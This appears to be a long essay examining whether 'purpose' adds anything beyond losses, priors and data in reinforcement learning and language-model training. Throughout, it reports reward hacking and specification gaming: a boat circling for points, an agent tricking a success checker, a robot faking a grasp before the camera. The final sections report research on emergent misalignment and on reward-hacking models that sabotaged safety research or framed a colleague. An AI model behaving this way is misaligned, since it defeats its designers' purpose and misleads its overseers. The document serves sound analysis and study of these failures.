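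Bowling and colleagues show that the same repair works for every purpose that satisfies the first four axioms. Those axioms guarantee that each whole trajectory can be given a number, its utility, so that ranking lotteries by their average utility puts them in the correct order. After each step, Alice can give a reward equal to the change in utility, and these rewards add up to the utility of the whole trajectory. This can require a lot of memory, because in the worst case the reward depends on the entire history, and 20 pulls of a two-way lever have more than a million possible histories. The matching task requires remembering only one pull.

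The repair does not handle one example from Abel and colleagues. Suppose Alice wants the mouse to be ready to pull the left lever in a third room that it never enters. Policies that differ only in that room produce identical trajectories, so no reward for what happens in a run can distinguish them, even if it depends on the run's whole history. Bowling and colleagues exclude such purposes by assumption. Although no reward in this environment can express what Alice wants, a training objective still can. She can start some runs in the third room, which changes the data, or add a loss on the network's output for that room.

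Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments separately even though no single Markov reward expresses it in all of them. Giving the mouse the same purpose in every building may therefore require a different reward for each one, or a reward with more memory.

### Whether a single number is enough

Vamplew and colleagues argue that agents need a list of rewards, one for each thing that matters, and that a weighted sum of the list is a poor substitute. Suppose one policy brings a mouse 10 units of food and no water, another brings 10 units of water and no food, and a third brings 4 of each. If the weights add up to 1, the third policy always scores 4, and at least one of the others scores 5 or more. No choice of weights can therefore make the third policy score highest, even though it is the only one that provides both the food and the water a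 mouse needs.

Alice could also use a scalar reward that isn't a weighted sum. At the end of each run, she could give the mouse a single reward equal to the smaller of its two totals. The balanced policy would then receive 4 and the others 0. The purposes that no scalar reward can express are narrower, such as limits on an average and absolute priorities over all possible risks.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) criticizes the axioms. It challenges completeness by asking what common scale could measure both a walk on the beach and a breakfast. Its objection to independence is the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice differs from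 the first only in replacing an 89% chance of $1 million with an 89% chance of nothing in both options, so independence requires the same answer. The paper does not conclude that researchers should abandon reward, but it does recommend that designers know which restrictions they accept when they write one and stay open to other ways of describing goals.

Their objections count against Sutton's hypothesis more than against objectives in general. A designer who cannot compare justice with mercy will still get a network that strikes some balance between them, because training produces a network either way. If she doesn't choose the balance, the inductive bias may determine it. She can also score the two separately, train several networks and choose between them after seeing how they behave. An objective can also reflect attitudes to risk if it depends on the whole distribution of returns and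 not only on their average.

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) use the axioms to show how living things differ from reward maximisers, without disputing the hypothesis on its own terms. They argue that completeness fails because evolution produces organisms for different niches, and there is no fact about whether grass is better than grasshoppers. Independence fails within a single organism because its temperature and acidity have lethal limits, and because gathering food within a risk budget is a constrained goal, like that of the mouse with the kitchen and the pantry.

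The argument about completeness is weaker than the one about independence. Completeness is a condition on preferences that somebody holds or wants to convey. Hamidi and Deacon themselves call evolution non-teleological, so it has no preferences that could be incomplete. Their argument about independence does succeed against a single reward maximised on average. But they state the organism's goal as a constrained Markov decision process, a standard form of objective in which the agent maximises one reward while keeping the averages of others within limits.

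Hamidi and Deacon also ask where rewards come from. In their view, an agent that gets its reward from an engineer has only borrowed norms, while a living thing's norms arise from its own work to stay in existence. The source of a reward may matter to whether a machine can have purposes of its own, but it doesn't change what the learner receives. A reward function written by an engineer would train the same network as an identical one produced by simulated evolution.

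### Reward as a language for purposes

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) separates a purpose from the reward that expresses it, using the distinction between form and meaning from linguistics. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but describe the same event. Similarly, rewards are a form whose meaning is a ranking of policies, so a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Doubling every reward changes the numbers without changing the ranking.

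On this account, the matching-lever task shows a limit of one language, that of Markov rewards. Abel and Ho list several languages that can express more, including constrained goals, lexicographic goals, temporal logic (which can describe the order of events), and programs that compute rewards. They also restate the 2021 theorem too strongly, as though every finite environment contained an inexpressible task, when a single room with two levers has none.

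A defender of telos can find some support here, because combining two goals can lead to different behaviour than averaging the behaviours that serve each one. Abel and Ho describe a rat that wants a big cheese and a small blue one in one situation, and the big cheese and a small pink one in another. Averaging the two best routes might send the rat straight to the big cheese, past both small ones. Combining the goals before planning gives a route that collects all three. The wording of a goal can matter too, since "cook at home more" is easier to plan from than "eat out less", although they recommend much the same behaviour.

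These are good reasons to state goals explicitly, but they favour one form of objective over another. Abel and Ho suspect that any account of goals that relates to experience can be expressed as some kind of preference relation. If the relation is complete and transitive, an objective is easy to derive from it. A computer can store only finitely many networks of a given size, so each network's place in the ranking is a number that training could try to raise. Specifying a goal as an objective is easy at this level of generality, but such an objective explains no more than the loss made to fit the mouse that walks in circles.

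### Writing the right reward

A purpose that a reward can express may still be hard to write down, and *Agent-centric learning* (2025) treats expressing it and writing it down as separate problems. The mathematician Norbert Wiener worries about the second in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He warns that before starting a machine that acts too fast for them to intervene, people need to check that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want and not just something that resembles it. If someone programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, unsaleable bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on a war game might win on points while sacrificing national survival.

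*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, many of which support Wiener's point. The best-known is from 2016, when researchers trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. They used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed, caught fire and never finished, yet scored about 20% more than human players on average.

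In a StarCraft II task, the designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units and their shields. Some enemies' shields regenerate, so the agents let them recover and then attacked again. Abel and Ho describe the remedy for such loops when they discuss reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning. The remedy is to penalize lost progress as well as reward gains. Without that penalty, a runner who earns a bonus for beating yesterday's time does best by alternately slowing down and improving. If the StarCraft designers had penalized the agents for every shield point the enemy regained, destroying 50 points and waiting for them to return would have earned no net reward, ignoring discounting.

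Sometimes designers know the right reward but cannot use it. Winning the dungeon game NetHack is easy to detect but so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning would learn nothing. Trainers therefore commonly use the game's score, and in a 2021 competition many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters. In a later experiment, an agent had the smaller task of finding a character called the Oracle. It succeeded 40% of the time without making the difficult descent to reach the Oracle. It ate a hallucinogenic yellow mold, which made nearby monsters change appearance at random, and waited until one looked like the Oracle. The program that checked for success counted this as finding the real one.

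Relying on human judgement doesn't remove the problem. A robot hand trained to grasp an object using people's comparisons of video clips learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. Researchers also trained a language model using a second model's scores for positive sentiment, and it steered every story towards a wedding party.

### The objective that nobody wrote

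A reward can express the purpose in each of these cases. Rewarding the boat for finishing ahead of the others, for example, takes a few lines of code. A sceptic can therefore say that the boat's purpose was just the objective its designers should have written, and that "telos" is a grand name for a corrected reward function.

For CoastRunners this is nearly right, but the word "corrected" needs explaining. Circling in the lagoon was a success by the score the agent trained on. Calling it a failure requires a standard outside the loss, the prior and the data, and the designers' purpose supplies one. If two teams had used the same score, one hoping for a fast boat and the other for a high-scoring one, they would have trained the same boat and disagreed about whether it worked.

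The sceptic also assumes that a complete objective existed and was merely left out. The researchers who trained the language model probably had no rule, even an unwritten one, for how many weddings are too many, but they could recognise the result as wrong when they saw it. Such a purpose is closer to an incomplete ranking, in which some outcomes have a clear place and others have none until somebody thinks about them.

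The purpose is also not the same as the verdicts people give. The people watching the robot hand approved of the false grasps. They were wrong by their own standard, and the researchers then added visual cues to help them judge depth. People can use a purpose to correct both a reward function and their own judgements, but the learner receives none of it until somebody turns it into a reward, an example or some other part of training. A telic signal would add something if it brought more of that capacity for correction into training than an ordinary reward does.

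## Proposed purpose-based training signals, rewritten as losses

Several proposed purpose-based signals come with a formula, so we can try to rewrite each one as a loss, a prior or a data distribution and see what the rewritten version leaves out.

### Telic states

Nadav Amir, Angela Langdon and Stas Tiomkin give their fullest account of telic states in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*. They start from the seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who held that people group things by the purposes they serve. A mug and a glass are both cups to someone who wants a drink. Designers of reinforcement learning systems usually choose a list of situations, or states, and then attach rewards to them. The telic account starts with the goal, which determines both what counts as a state and which states are better.

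A goal here is a ranking of probability distributions over trajectories, much as in the proof by Bowling and colleagues. Distributions that rank equally belong to the same telic state. Suppose a woman can walk to the park by six routes. If she cares only about reaching the park, all six are in the same telic state. If she also wants coffee on the way, the routes that pass a café are in a different state from those that don't. More generally, a telic state might contain every distribution over routes that has the same probability of passing the café.

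The measure of distance between a policy and a desired telic state is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(h) ln[P(h)/Q(h)]

where h runs over trajectories. It is zero when P and Q agree, and its unit is the nat. The "telic distance" from a policy π to a telic state S is the smallest value of D(P ‖ P_π) for any P in S, where P_π is the distribution of trajectories that the policy produces. Each update takes a gradient step that reduces this distance. *States as goal-directed concepts* (2023) already contains a gradient method of this kind.

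For a constructed example, suppose that three of the six routes pass the café and the woman picks among all six at random. Half of her walks now pass it, and the goal is 90%. The nearest distribution in the telic state makes each café route 1.8 times as likely as before and each of the others 0.2 times as likely. The telic distance is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 nats

The appendix to *Goals and the Structure of Experience* puts the target distribution first, which gives 0.37 nats. Swapping the two distributions would give 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51 nats. The order follows from Sanov's theorem, which describes how often random samples look untypical. If the woman keeps her present habits, the chance that a long series of walks happens to include the café 90% of the time falls by a factor of about 40 for every ten walks added. Reducing the telic distance makes that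 chance fall more slowly.

### The café goal as a loss and as data

Let p be the probability that a walk passes the café. The telic distance is then an ordinary loss:

loss(p) = 0.9 ln(0.9/p) + 0.1 ln[0.1/(1 − p)]

The loss falls from 0.37 at p = 0.5 to zero at p = 0.9, then rises as p increases further. A programmer could train a model with it without knowing the concept of telos.

A trainer can also put the same goal into the data. Up to a constant, this loss is the average of −ln(probability) over a set of walks, 90% of which pass the café. This is the pointwise loss from the one-parameter mouse example, so the trainer could collect such walks and train the policy to imitate them.

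A fixed collection of walks is more specific than the goal, however, because it also sets how often to take each café route. Suppose the woman already takes one café route twice as often as another. The nearest distribution in the telic state keeps that ratio, since wanting coffee gives her no reason to change it, but training on a dataset with equal shares of the two routes would remove it. To reproduce the telic training run, the data would have to keep changing with the policy. The trainer would have to take the woman's own walks and reweight them after every update, starting with weights of 1.8 for walks past the café and 0.2 for the rest.

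### A fixed objective with moving rewards

No fixed reward for each walk expresses the café goal. If a walk that passes the café earns a, a walk that doesn't earns b, and p is the probability of passing it, then the average reward is pa + (1 − p)b. This is linear in p, so it is either constant or highest at p = 0 or p = 1, and it never peaks at 0.9. The goal violates the independence axiom because a 90:10 mixture of "always pass the café" and "never pass it" is better than either.

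A reward can still guide each update if it is allowed to change. The gradient step on the telic distance is identical to a standard policy-gradient step that rewards each walk by its probability under the target divided by its probability under the current policy. These rewards depend on p:

| Share of walks passing the café | Reward for passing it | Reward for not passing it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.80 | 0.20 |
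| 80% | 1.13 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 2.00 |

Training favours the café when 50% of the woman's walks go there, but favours walks that avoid it when 95% do, although the objective is the same. Whether a walk without coffee is a good one depends on how often she takes the others. A pointwise loss, which scores each walk separately, cannot express this unless somebody builds the proportions into the data. This difference between telic states and pointwise losses does not depend on vague talk about purpose.

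Reinforcement learning already has a theory of such objectives. It usually describes a policy by its occupancy measure, the share of time that the agent spends taking each action in each state, with later steps discounted. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the definition

λ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The usual expected return is proportional to Σ r(s, a) λ(s, a), the sum of the occupancies λ(s, a) weighted by reward. A "general utility" replaces this sum with any function F(λ). When F is concave, meaning that a mixture of two occupancies scores at least as high as the average of their scores, maximizing F is a form of convex reinforcement learning.

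Suppose a mouse should divide its time evenly between two rooms, and let λ₁ and λ₂ be the shares of time it spends in rooms 1 and 2. One suitable objective is the entropy, −λ₁ ln λ₁ − λ₂ ln λ₂, which is highest when the shares are equal. Its slope with respect to each share is −ln λ − 1. If the mouse spends 80% of its time in room 1, the slope is −0.78 for room 1 and 0.61 for room 2, so a learner that uses the slopes as rewards sends the mouse to room 2. If the mouse then spends 70% of its time in room 2, room 1 becomes more rewarding.

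*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) builds an algorithm on this fact. Each update uses a conventional value function, but the algorithm has to re-estimate the reward each time because the reward depends on the current occupancy. According to *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025), though, nonlinear utilities rule out dynamic programming, the usual way to compute a state's value from the values of the states that follow. If the utility is concave and any constraints are convex, a combination of online learning and ordinary reinforcement learning can still solve the problem. This guarantee is weaker for neural networks because the occupancy depends on the network's parameters in a highly non-convex way.

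Telic states are more general than objectives on occupancy because an occupancy measure does not record the order of events. It cannot distinguish getting coffee before going to the park from getting it afterward unless the designer adds a memory of earlier events to the state. But the mathematics works without a purpose in both cases. For example, dividing time evenly between two rooms may serve no purpose, but it gives the same pattern of moving rewards.

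A designer who wants a fixed reward could treat 30 walks as one run and give a reward of 1 at the end if exactly 27 of them passed the café. The reward is then an ordinary scalar, but it trains a slightly different behaviour. The best policy is to keep a tally and skip the café on exactly three walks, whereas a woman with no memory who has a 90% chance of passing the café on each walk satisfies the telic goal.

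### What the agent ignores

In the other half of the telic proposal, the agent estimates its current telic state and acts on that estimate, ignoring differences that don't matter to its goal. A sceptic would call this an inductive bias, because it stops the learner from treating two histories differently when they are equivalent with respect to its goal.

Taken literally, the bias is too strong. Of two walkers who have not yet reached the café, one may need to turn left and the other right. Their histories so far are equivalent with respect to the goal, so a policy that depends only on the telic state would have to treat them alike. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* acknowledges that the grouping loses information and may not be optimal. A working system would also need to give the policy the walker's location.

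*Learning telic-controllable state representations* (Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin, 2024) allows for limited precision by treating two distributions as equivalent when their chances of success differ by at most ε. If ε is 0.1, then 50% is equivalent to 58% and 58% to 66%, but 50% is not equivalent to 66%. The rule therefore doesn't divide distributions into separate groups. The paper's navigation example avoids this problem by using fixed cut-offs.

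The strongest practical claim for telic states is that they would speed up learning on some tasks. Suppose a rat gets a food pellet only after visiting several places in the right order, each within a time limit. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* predicts that telic agents would learn such tasks faster than reward-optimising agents, which would generally need exponentially many states to record the places already visited. For ten places, that would mean 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. But because the order is fixed, a counter from 0 to 10 and one clock are enough to track the rat's progress.

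The telic rat can ignore everything else because the prediction assumes it has a "sufficiently detailed representation of its own goal". A fair test would therefore give the reward-based learner the same counter and clock. If a telic agent outperformed a learner without the counter, the extra information might be the only reason. Nobody seems to have run a fair test, or any other test of the prediction. The published demonstrations are a two-lever gambling problem solved on paper and a simulated random walk along a line. Neither includes a reward-based learner for comparison.

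### Subjective functions

In the main example that Gershman gives of an agent choosing its own objective, the agent picks a goal state g and gives itself a reward of 1 for being there and 0 elsewhere. Let V be the return that its policy would actually earn from this reward and V̂ the return that it currently expects. At each step the agent makes a prediction error δ, which is the bracket in the TD update. Gershman's "subjective function" is the expected prediction error,

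U = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …] = V − V̂

The second equality holds because each error subtracts the estimate for the current state and adds the discounted estimate for the next one. The intermediate estimates cancel, leaving only the estimate for the starting state. Gershman assumes that the estimates stay fixed while the errors accumulate.

Suppose a mouse can choose between three mazes. It has mastered the first, where it expects a value of 0.95 and gets 0.95. In the second it expects 0.50 but would get 0.86. The third is impossible, so it expects 0 and would get 0. The expected prediction errors are 0, 0.36 and 0. A mouse that chose goals by value alone would always run the first maze, but this mouse chooses by expected error and picks the second. Once it has learned that maze's value, the error there falls to zero and the mouse moves on.

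Gershman argues that this signal differs from a normal reward because it is internal to the agent. The second maze is worth 0.36 to this mouse and nothing to a mouse that already knows it. But he concedes that any two-level system of this kind can be written as an ordinary decision problem with a larger state. If the state includes the mouse's estimates, 0.36 is a normal reward for a normal action. He still prefers two levels, partly because the agent can search a much smaller space once it has settled on a goal, and partly because people also persist with poor goals after choosing them.

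If the goal is fixed and V̂ is frozen, subtracting V̂ doesn't change which policy is best. The only new part of the proposal is therefore the choice of goals, which is unfinished. To prefer the second maze, the mouse has to know that the maze's value is higher than 0.50, its own estimate. It therefore needs another predictor that predicts the errors in its estimates. Gershman notes that the goal-choosing policy has to make such predictions, and that his framework is not yet a practical algorithm.

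### Empowerment

Some signals are meant to give an agent a purpose without naming any outcome. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed one of them, empowerment, in 2005, and Amir and colleagues point to it as a relative of their own criterion for good goals. The empowerment of a state is the largest amount of information that the agent's next n actions can carry about where it will end up:

E(s) = max I(actions ; later state)

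Here I is mutual information, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. When each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach in n steps. A mouse in an open square can move to any of four neighbouring squares, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a dead end, three of the four moves run into a wall and leave the mouse where it is, so it can end up in only two places and its empowerment is 1 bit.

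The idea is that an agent that seeks empowerment keeps its options open, which is useful whatever it may later need to do. Empowerment is easy to rewrite as an ordinary Markov reward because it depends on the state and the maze's layout, but not on the policy. A programmer can therefore calculate it for every square and use the results as the reward.

A table of these rewards applies to only one maze. "Keep your options open" also lets us predict what the mouse will do in the next one, as does the formula for E, which is itself an objective. Maximizing E can also conflict with what the designers want. If the cheese is in a dead end, a mouse that cares only about empowerment will leave it there.

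### Expected free energy

Expected free energy comes from active inference, a theory of brain and behaviour that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed. An agent has a distribution P(o) over the outcomes it prefers, and it predicts the distribution Q(o) that each policy would bring about. It then favours policies with a low value of

G = D(Q(o) ‖ P(o)) + ambiguity

where ambiguity is the average uncertainty about what the agent would observe if it knew the true state. For the walk to the park, suppose that P gives the café a probability of 0.9 and that nobody could mistake whether a walk passes it, so the ambiguity is zero. Then G is 0.51 nats. This is the same divergence as in the telic example but in the other direction, with the policy first. Both versions are lowest at 90%, but they treat impossible outcomes differently. If the goal were 100%, the telic distance from a walker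 at 50% would be 0.69, while G would be infinite.

We can split G into two parts:

G = −E[ln P(o)] − (expected information gain) = 1.20 − 0.69 = 0.51

The −E[ln P(o)] part is equivalent to a fixed reward of ln 0.9 = −0.11 for passing the café and ln 0.1 = −2.30 for missing it. With this term alone, the woman would pass the café every time. The information gain is what she expects to learn from seeing the outcome. It acts as a bonus for uncertain outcomes, so she does best by passing the café 90% of the time. Because the bonus depends on her current policy, the rewards change as the policy changes, like those in the table.

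Supporters of active inference like that expected free energy, G, produces both goal-seeking and curiosity, so the designer doesn't have to add an exploration bonus and choose its weight. G gives equal weight to a nat of preference and a nat of information, but the designer can still shift the balance by changing the preferences, P. For example, squaring preferred probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.988 and 0.012, which has the same effect as doubling the weight on reward. Unless something independent of the designer fixes P, expected free energy is a reward plus an information bonus with an adjustable balance.

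### Agents that set their own goals

Autotelic agents generate and select their own goals as well as learning to achieve them, so they need a rule for choosing goals. Rewarding prediction error works poorly, because the agent can get stuck watching something that stays unpredictable, such as static on a screen. According to Gershman, Oudeyer and colleagues found in 2007 that improvement in prediction is a better guide than the current level of error. One version of this approach, called competence progress, favours goals at which the agent's performance is changing.

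Suppose a mouse's success rate recently rose from 95% to 96% in an easy maze and from 30% to 50% in a medium one, and stayed at zero in an impossible one. If the mouse chooses each maze in proportion to its progress there, it will pick the medium one 0.20/0.21, or about 95%, of the time.

Rewritten, a self-set goal is mainly a matter of data. The network receives the goal g as an extra input, and training increases

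J(θ) = Σ p(g) J_g(θ)

where J_g is the expected return for goal g and p(g) is how often that goal comes up. In ordinary training the designer chooses p. Here, a program recalculates p from the mouse's record. Amir and colleagues propose something similar for telic states. They limit how far the policy can move in one update, and when a desired telic state is too far away, their algorithm inserts an intermediate one. This amounts to a limit on step size plus a curriculum.

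A log of the goals the mouse chose is a poor substitute for the rule that produced them. If we give the log to an identical mouse with the same random numbers, the second run will match the first. But a mouse with different random numbers may get a maze it has already mastered or isn't ready for, whereas the rule would have adapted to it. So the data distribution is enough to reproduce one run, but we need the rule to predict others, and the rule is a few lines of code that refer to success rates, not purposes.

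Human goal-setting suggests why people find a loss unsatisfying as an account of purpose. Gershman describes an experiment by Chu and Schulz with four- and five-year-olds in a room where some pencils were within easy reach and others could be reached only by jumping. Most children took an easy pencil when told to fetch one, but they tended to jump when told to play a game to get it. Gershman suggests that children at play choose goals that will teach them something about their own abilities. That could be right, but it explains the jumping as a way to increase a quantity, how much the children learn, and so makes their play look more like pursuing an objective.

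### Proxy teleology

All of these agents follow a standard that somebody else wrote. A human supplies the task, reward or prompt, and however well the system reasons about it, the criterion of success stays outside the system. Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) call this proxy teleology in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, and argue that open-ended intelligence needs a system that can revise its own purposes.

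The argument starts from saturation. A purpose makes some signals meaningful and others irrelevant, and a learner can use only the meaningful ones, so its performance has a ceiling that more computing power cannot raise. When performance comes within a small distance ε of that ceiling, the system should generate candidate purposes from its earlier ones and adopt one that makes a previously ignored signal meaningful.

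Hegelich and colleagues state that any growing stream of experience will bring the learner within ε of its ceiling, but their assumptions guarantee only that performance levels off somewhere. A mouse that keeps seeing nearly identical mazes may stop improving well below the best it could do with more varied ones. The mouse would also need to know its ceiling to tell whether it had reached it. And reaching a ceiling is not a defect if the purpose is to find the cheese and the mouse always finds it.

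An obvious objection to the proposal is that the rule for revising purposes is itself specified. Hegelich and colleagues come close to granting this when they say that the system needs an "explicit a priori meta-telos", an instruction to construct new purposes whenever the existing ones are exhausted. If a human installs that instruction, it seems to be proxy teleology by their own definition. They could answer that the system may revise the meta-telos too, but it would then need a standard for doing so. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* describes the same regress for preferences about preferences. It tries to stop the regress with a property that would help with any goal, namely that the agent can reach all of its telic states by small changes of policy, but the designers specified that property too.

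Hegelich and colleagues also prove a theorem that supports the reply. If a fixed program starts from a fixed state and produces a sequence of n frameworks for reasoning, then the program, the starting state and n are enough to describe the whole sequence, and n takes only about 2 log₂ n bits. The shortest description of the sequence therefore cannot keep growing in proportion to n. They conclude that a bounded system needs outside information, for example from other agents and a shared memory. In the sceptic's terms, a system that keeps revising its purposes in new ways is a program plus data.

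The theorem is about novelty, though, rather than purpose. A mouse that chooses between two mazes by flipping a coin adds one bit to its history with each flip, so a description of 1,000 choices will usually take about 1,000 bits. Its history keeps growing in the required way, but nobody would say the coin helps the mouse revise its purposes. Hegelich and colleagues impose further conditions, for example that a new framework should settle some question the old one could not, and separating revision from noise depends on those conditions.

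Whether "the revision rule is itself specified" explains anything depends on the rule. It does for the mouse that follows competence progress, because given the rule and the success rates, we can predict that the mouse will choose the harder maze and say what would make it choose differently. Hegelich and colleagues leave the rules for generating purposes largely open and require that at least two successors remain possible each time. If we know only that such a rule exists, we can predict only that the next purpose will take in something the earlier ones left out. The sceptic's reply is then true but only relabels the problem, much like counting a programmer's hand edits to the weights as inductive bias. The telos defender's claim that "the system revises its own purposes" doesn't predict the next purpose either.

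If the reply is meant to show that a specified system cannot have purposes of its own, it also proves too much, because it would apply to people. Genes and upbringing shape how people revise their goals, but we don't usually conclude that a woman who gives up law for music is pursuing someone else's purpose. Two mice with the same revision rule could end up with different goals in different buildings, and their designers might not have foreseen either goal. We can reasonably say that those goals belong to the mice in a way that a built-in reward for cheese does not. But the difference is in where the goals come from, and the rule and each mouse's history explain that.

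A system can also revise its purpose without correcting it. Suppose the CoastRunners boat had chosen its goals by expected prediction error. Once it could predict exactly the reward from circling in the lagoon, the error would fall to zero and it would try something else. It might finish the race, or it might start crashing somewhere else. It would leave the lagoon because it had nothing more to learn there, even if the designers had wanted it to circle.

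## Stating the purpose in the training text

The signals discussed so far reach the learner as numbers. A language model, which is a network that learns to predict text, can also receive a purpose in words. Developers first train such a model on a vast body of human writing, a stage called pretraining. They then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples, each with a prompt x and a response y. The usual loss for an example is

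loss = −log p(y | x)

This objective scores only the words of the response, not the prompt. A developer can therefore add a sentence to the prompt x about what the response is for, leave the response y unchanged, and see whether the model learns something different.

We clearly don't need to talk about telos to specify the training run, because the sentence stating the purpose is part of the data, and a programmer who reads no English could reproduce the run by copying the file. It is less clear whether we can explain the result without it. A defender of telos can argue that nobody could have predicted the size or direction of the sentence's effect without describing what the behaviour was for.

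### Insecure code for a class

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on coding requests answered with insecure code. The users had not asked for security flaws, and the responses did not mention them. The models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompt resembled a coding task.

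The 2025 study had two controls. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure responses but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security course. Neither produced broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that insecure code written for a teacher can be explained without malicious intent.

A sceptic can restate this with Bayes' rule by treating the model as if it were inferring what kind of author wrote its examples. Suppose a malicious author answers a plain request with insecure code half the time, while a helpful author does so once in 200 times. Each example then multiplies the odds of a malicious author by 0.5/0.005 = 100, so three examples turn odds of a million to one against into even odds. If a teacher asks for insecure code, both authors supply it equally often, so the odds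 don't change. The stated purpose enters the calculation through the likelihood, which is a standard ingredient of learning. But whoever chose the figures of one half and one in 200 did so by thinking about why people write insecure code.

The classroom framing also protected the models less than it first appeared. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same teaching data and found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. When they wrapped the questions in a similar classroom framing, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero either way, and GPT-4o trained on the teaching data reached only 0.3% with the classroom framing. If a teacher's request made the code uninformative about its author, training on that code would not have made GPT-4.1 misaligned in either setting.

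### Inoculation prompting

Two papers from October 2025 describe a training technique that works much like the classroom control. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds a sentence to the training prompts that asks for or describes an unwanted behaviour, then leaves it out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals.

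For the insecure code, Tan and colleagues used the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which nearly eliminated emergent misalignment on ordinary questions, though the models still wrote insecure code. This fits poorly with the view that a stated purpose passes into the model. The sentence about Spanish gives no purpose. The teacher's request gives the code an innocent purpose and the "evil" sentence suggests a wicked one, yet both stop the misbehaviour from spreading.

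Tan and colleagues propose that these sentences make the responses less surprising, which leaves less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. A toy example shows how that could work. Suppose the model misbehaves with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g)) without the added sentence and 1/(1 + e^(−(g + c))) with it, where g is a general tendency and c is the extra tendency that the sentence brings out. Before training, g is −4, so the model misbehaves 1.8% of the time. Training on bad examples continues until the model misbehaves on 99% of its training prompts, which requires g, or g + c if the sentence is present, to reach 4.6. When the sentence is present, g and c have the same gradient and rise by equal amounts.

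| Sentence in the training prompts | c before training | g after training | Misbehaviour without the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.6 | 99% |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 0.3 | 57% |
| Strongly elicits the behaviour | 6 | −2.7 | 6% |

The calculation also predicts that the behaviour will return when the sentence is put back, because c has risen too. It needs only c and doesn't refer to a purpose. A developer can estimate c before training by adding the sentence and counting how often the model misbehaves.

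*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested that idea. The training data included coding solutions that worked only on the visible test, flattering replies to maths students, toxic Reddit comments, and restaurant reviews that were scored higher whenever they mentioned ambiance. In four of five cases, prompts that brought out the behaviour more strongly before training also protected better against it, with correlations of 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90. Squaring these suggests that how strongly a prompt brings out the behaviour accounts for between a third and four-fifths of the variation in how well it protects.

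The fifth case favours the defender. Before training, no prompt made the Qwen 2 base model cheat on the coding problems, so that measurement could not rank the prompts. Yet prompts that asked for cheating protected the model, while four unrelated instructions did much worse. Someone could have guessed this by reading the prompts. Similarly, Tan and colleagues found that a sentence saying the model's code often contains a subtle error prevented emergent misalignment, but a closely worded placebo that left out the error did not.

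However, understanding a prompt doesn't always help predict its effect. One prompt that Wichers and colleagues used against flattery was "Behave as if the above solution is correct". Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective, although the two versions appear to serve the same purpose.

### Cheating in reinforcement learning

The responses in these experiments were fixed in advance, whereas in reinforcement learning the model writes its own. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied this case in 2025 using coding tasks from the company's production training. Some of their models learned reward hacking, here meaning passing the tests without solving the problem. Those models also became more willing to cooperate with malicious users and to sabotage safety research. When the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the models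 still cheated, but their misalignment on other evaluations fell by 75 to 90%, as Dubiński and colleagues report. This comparison is less controlled than the one with insecure code, because a prompt that permits cheating can also change how and when the model cheats.

Attempts to reproduce these results with open models have had mixed success. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained Olmo and GPT-OSS models. The models consistently learned to cheat but did not consistently become misaligned. When the prompt described the cheats, the four most misaligned runs scored only 4.0 to 6.4% overall, although one run framed a colleague for wrongdoing in 27% of trials. They found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts.

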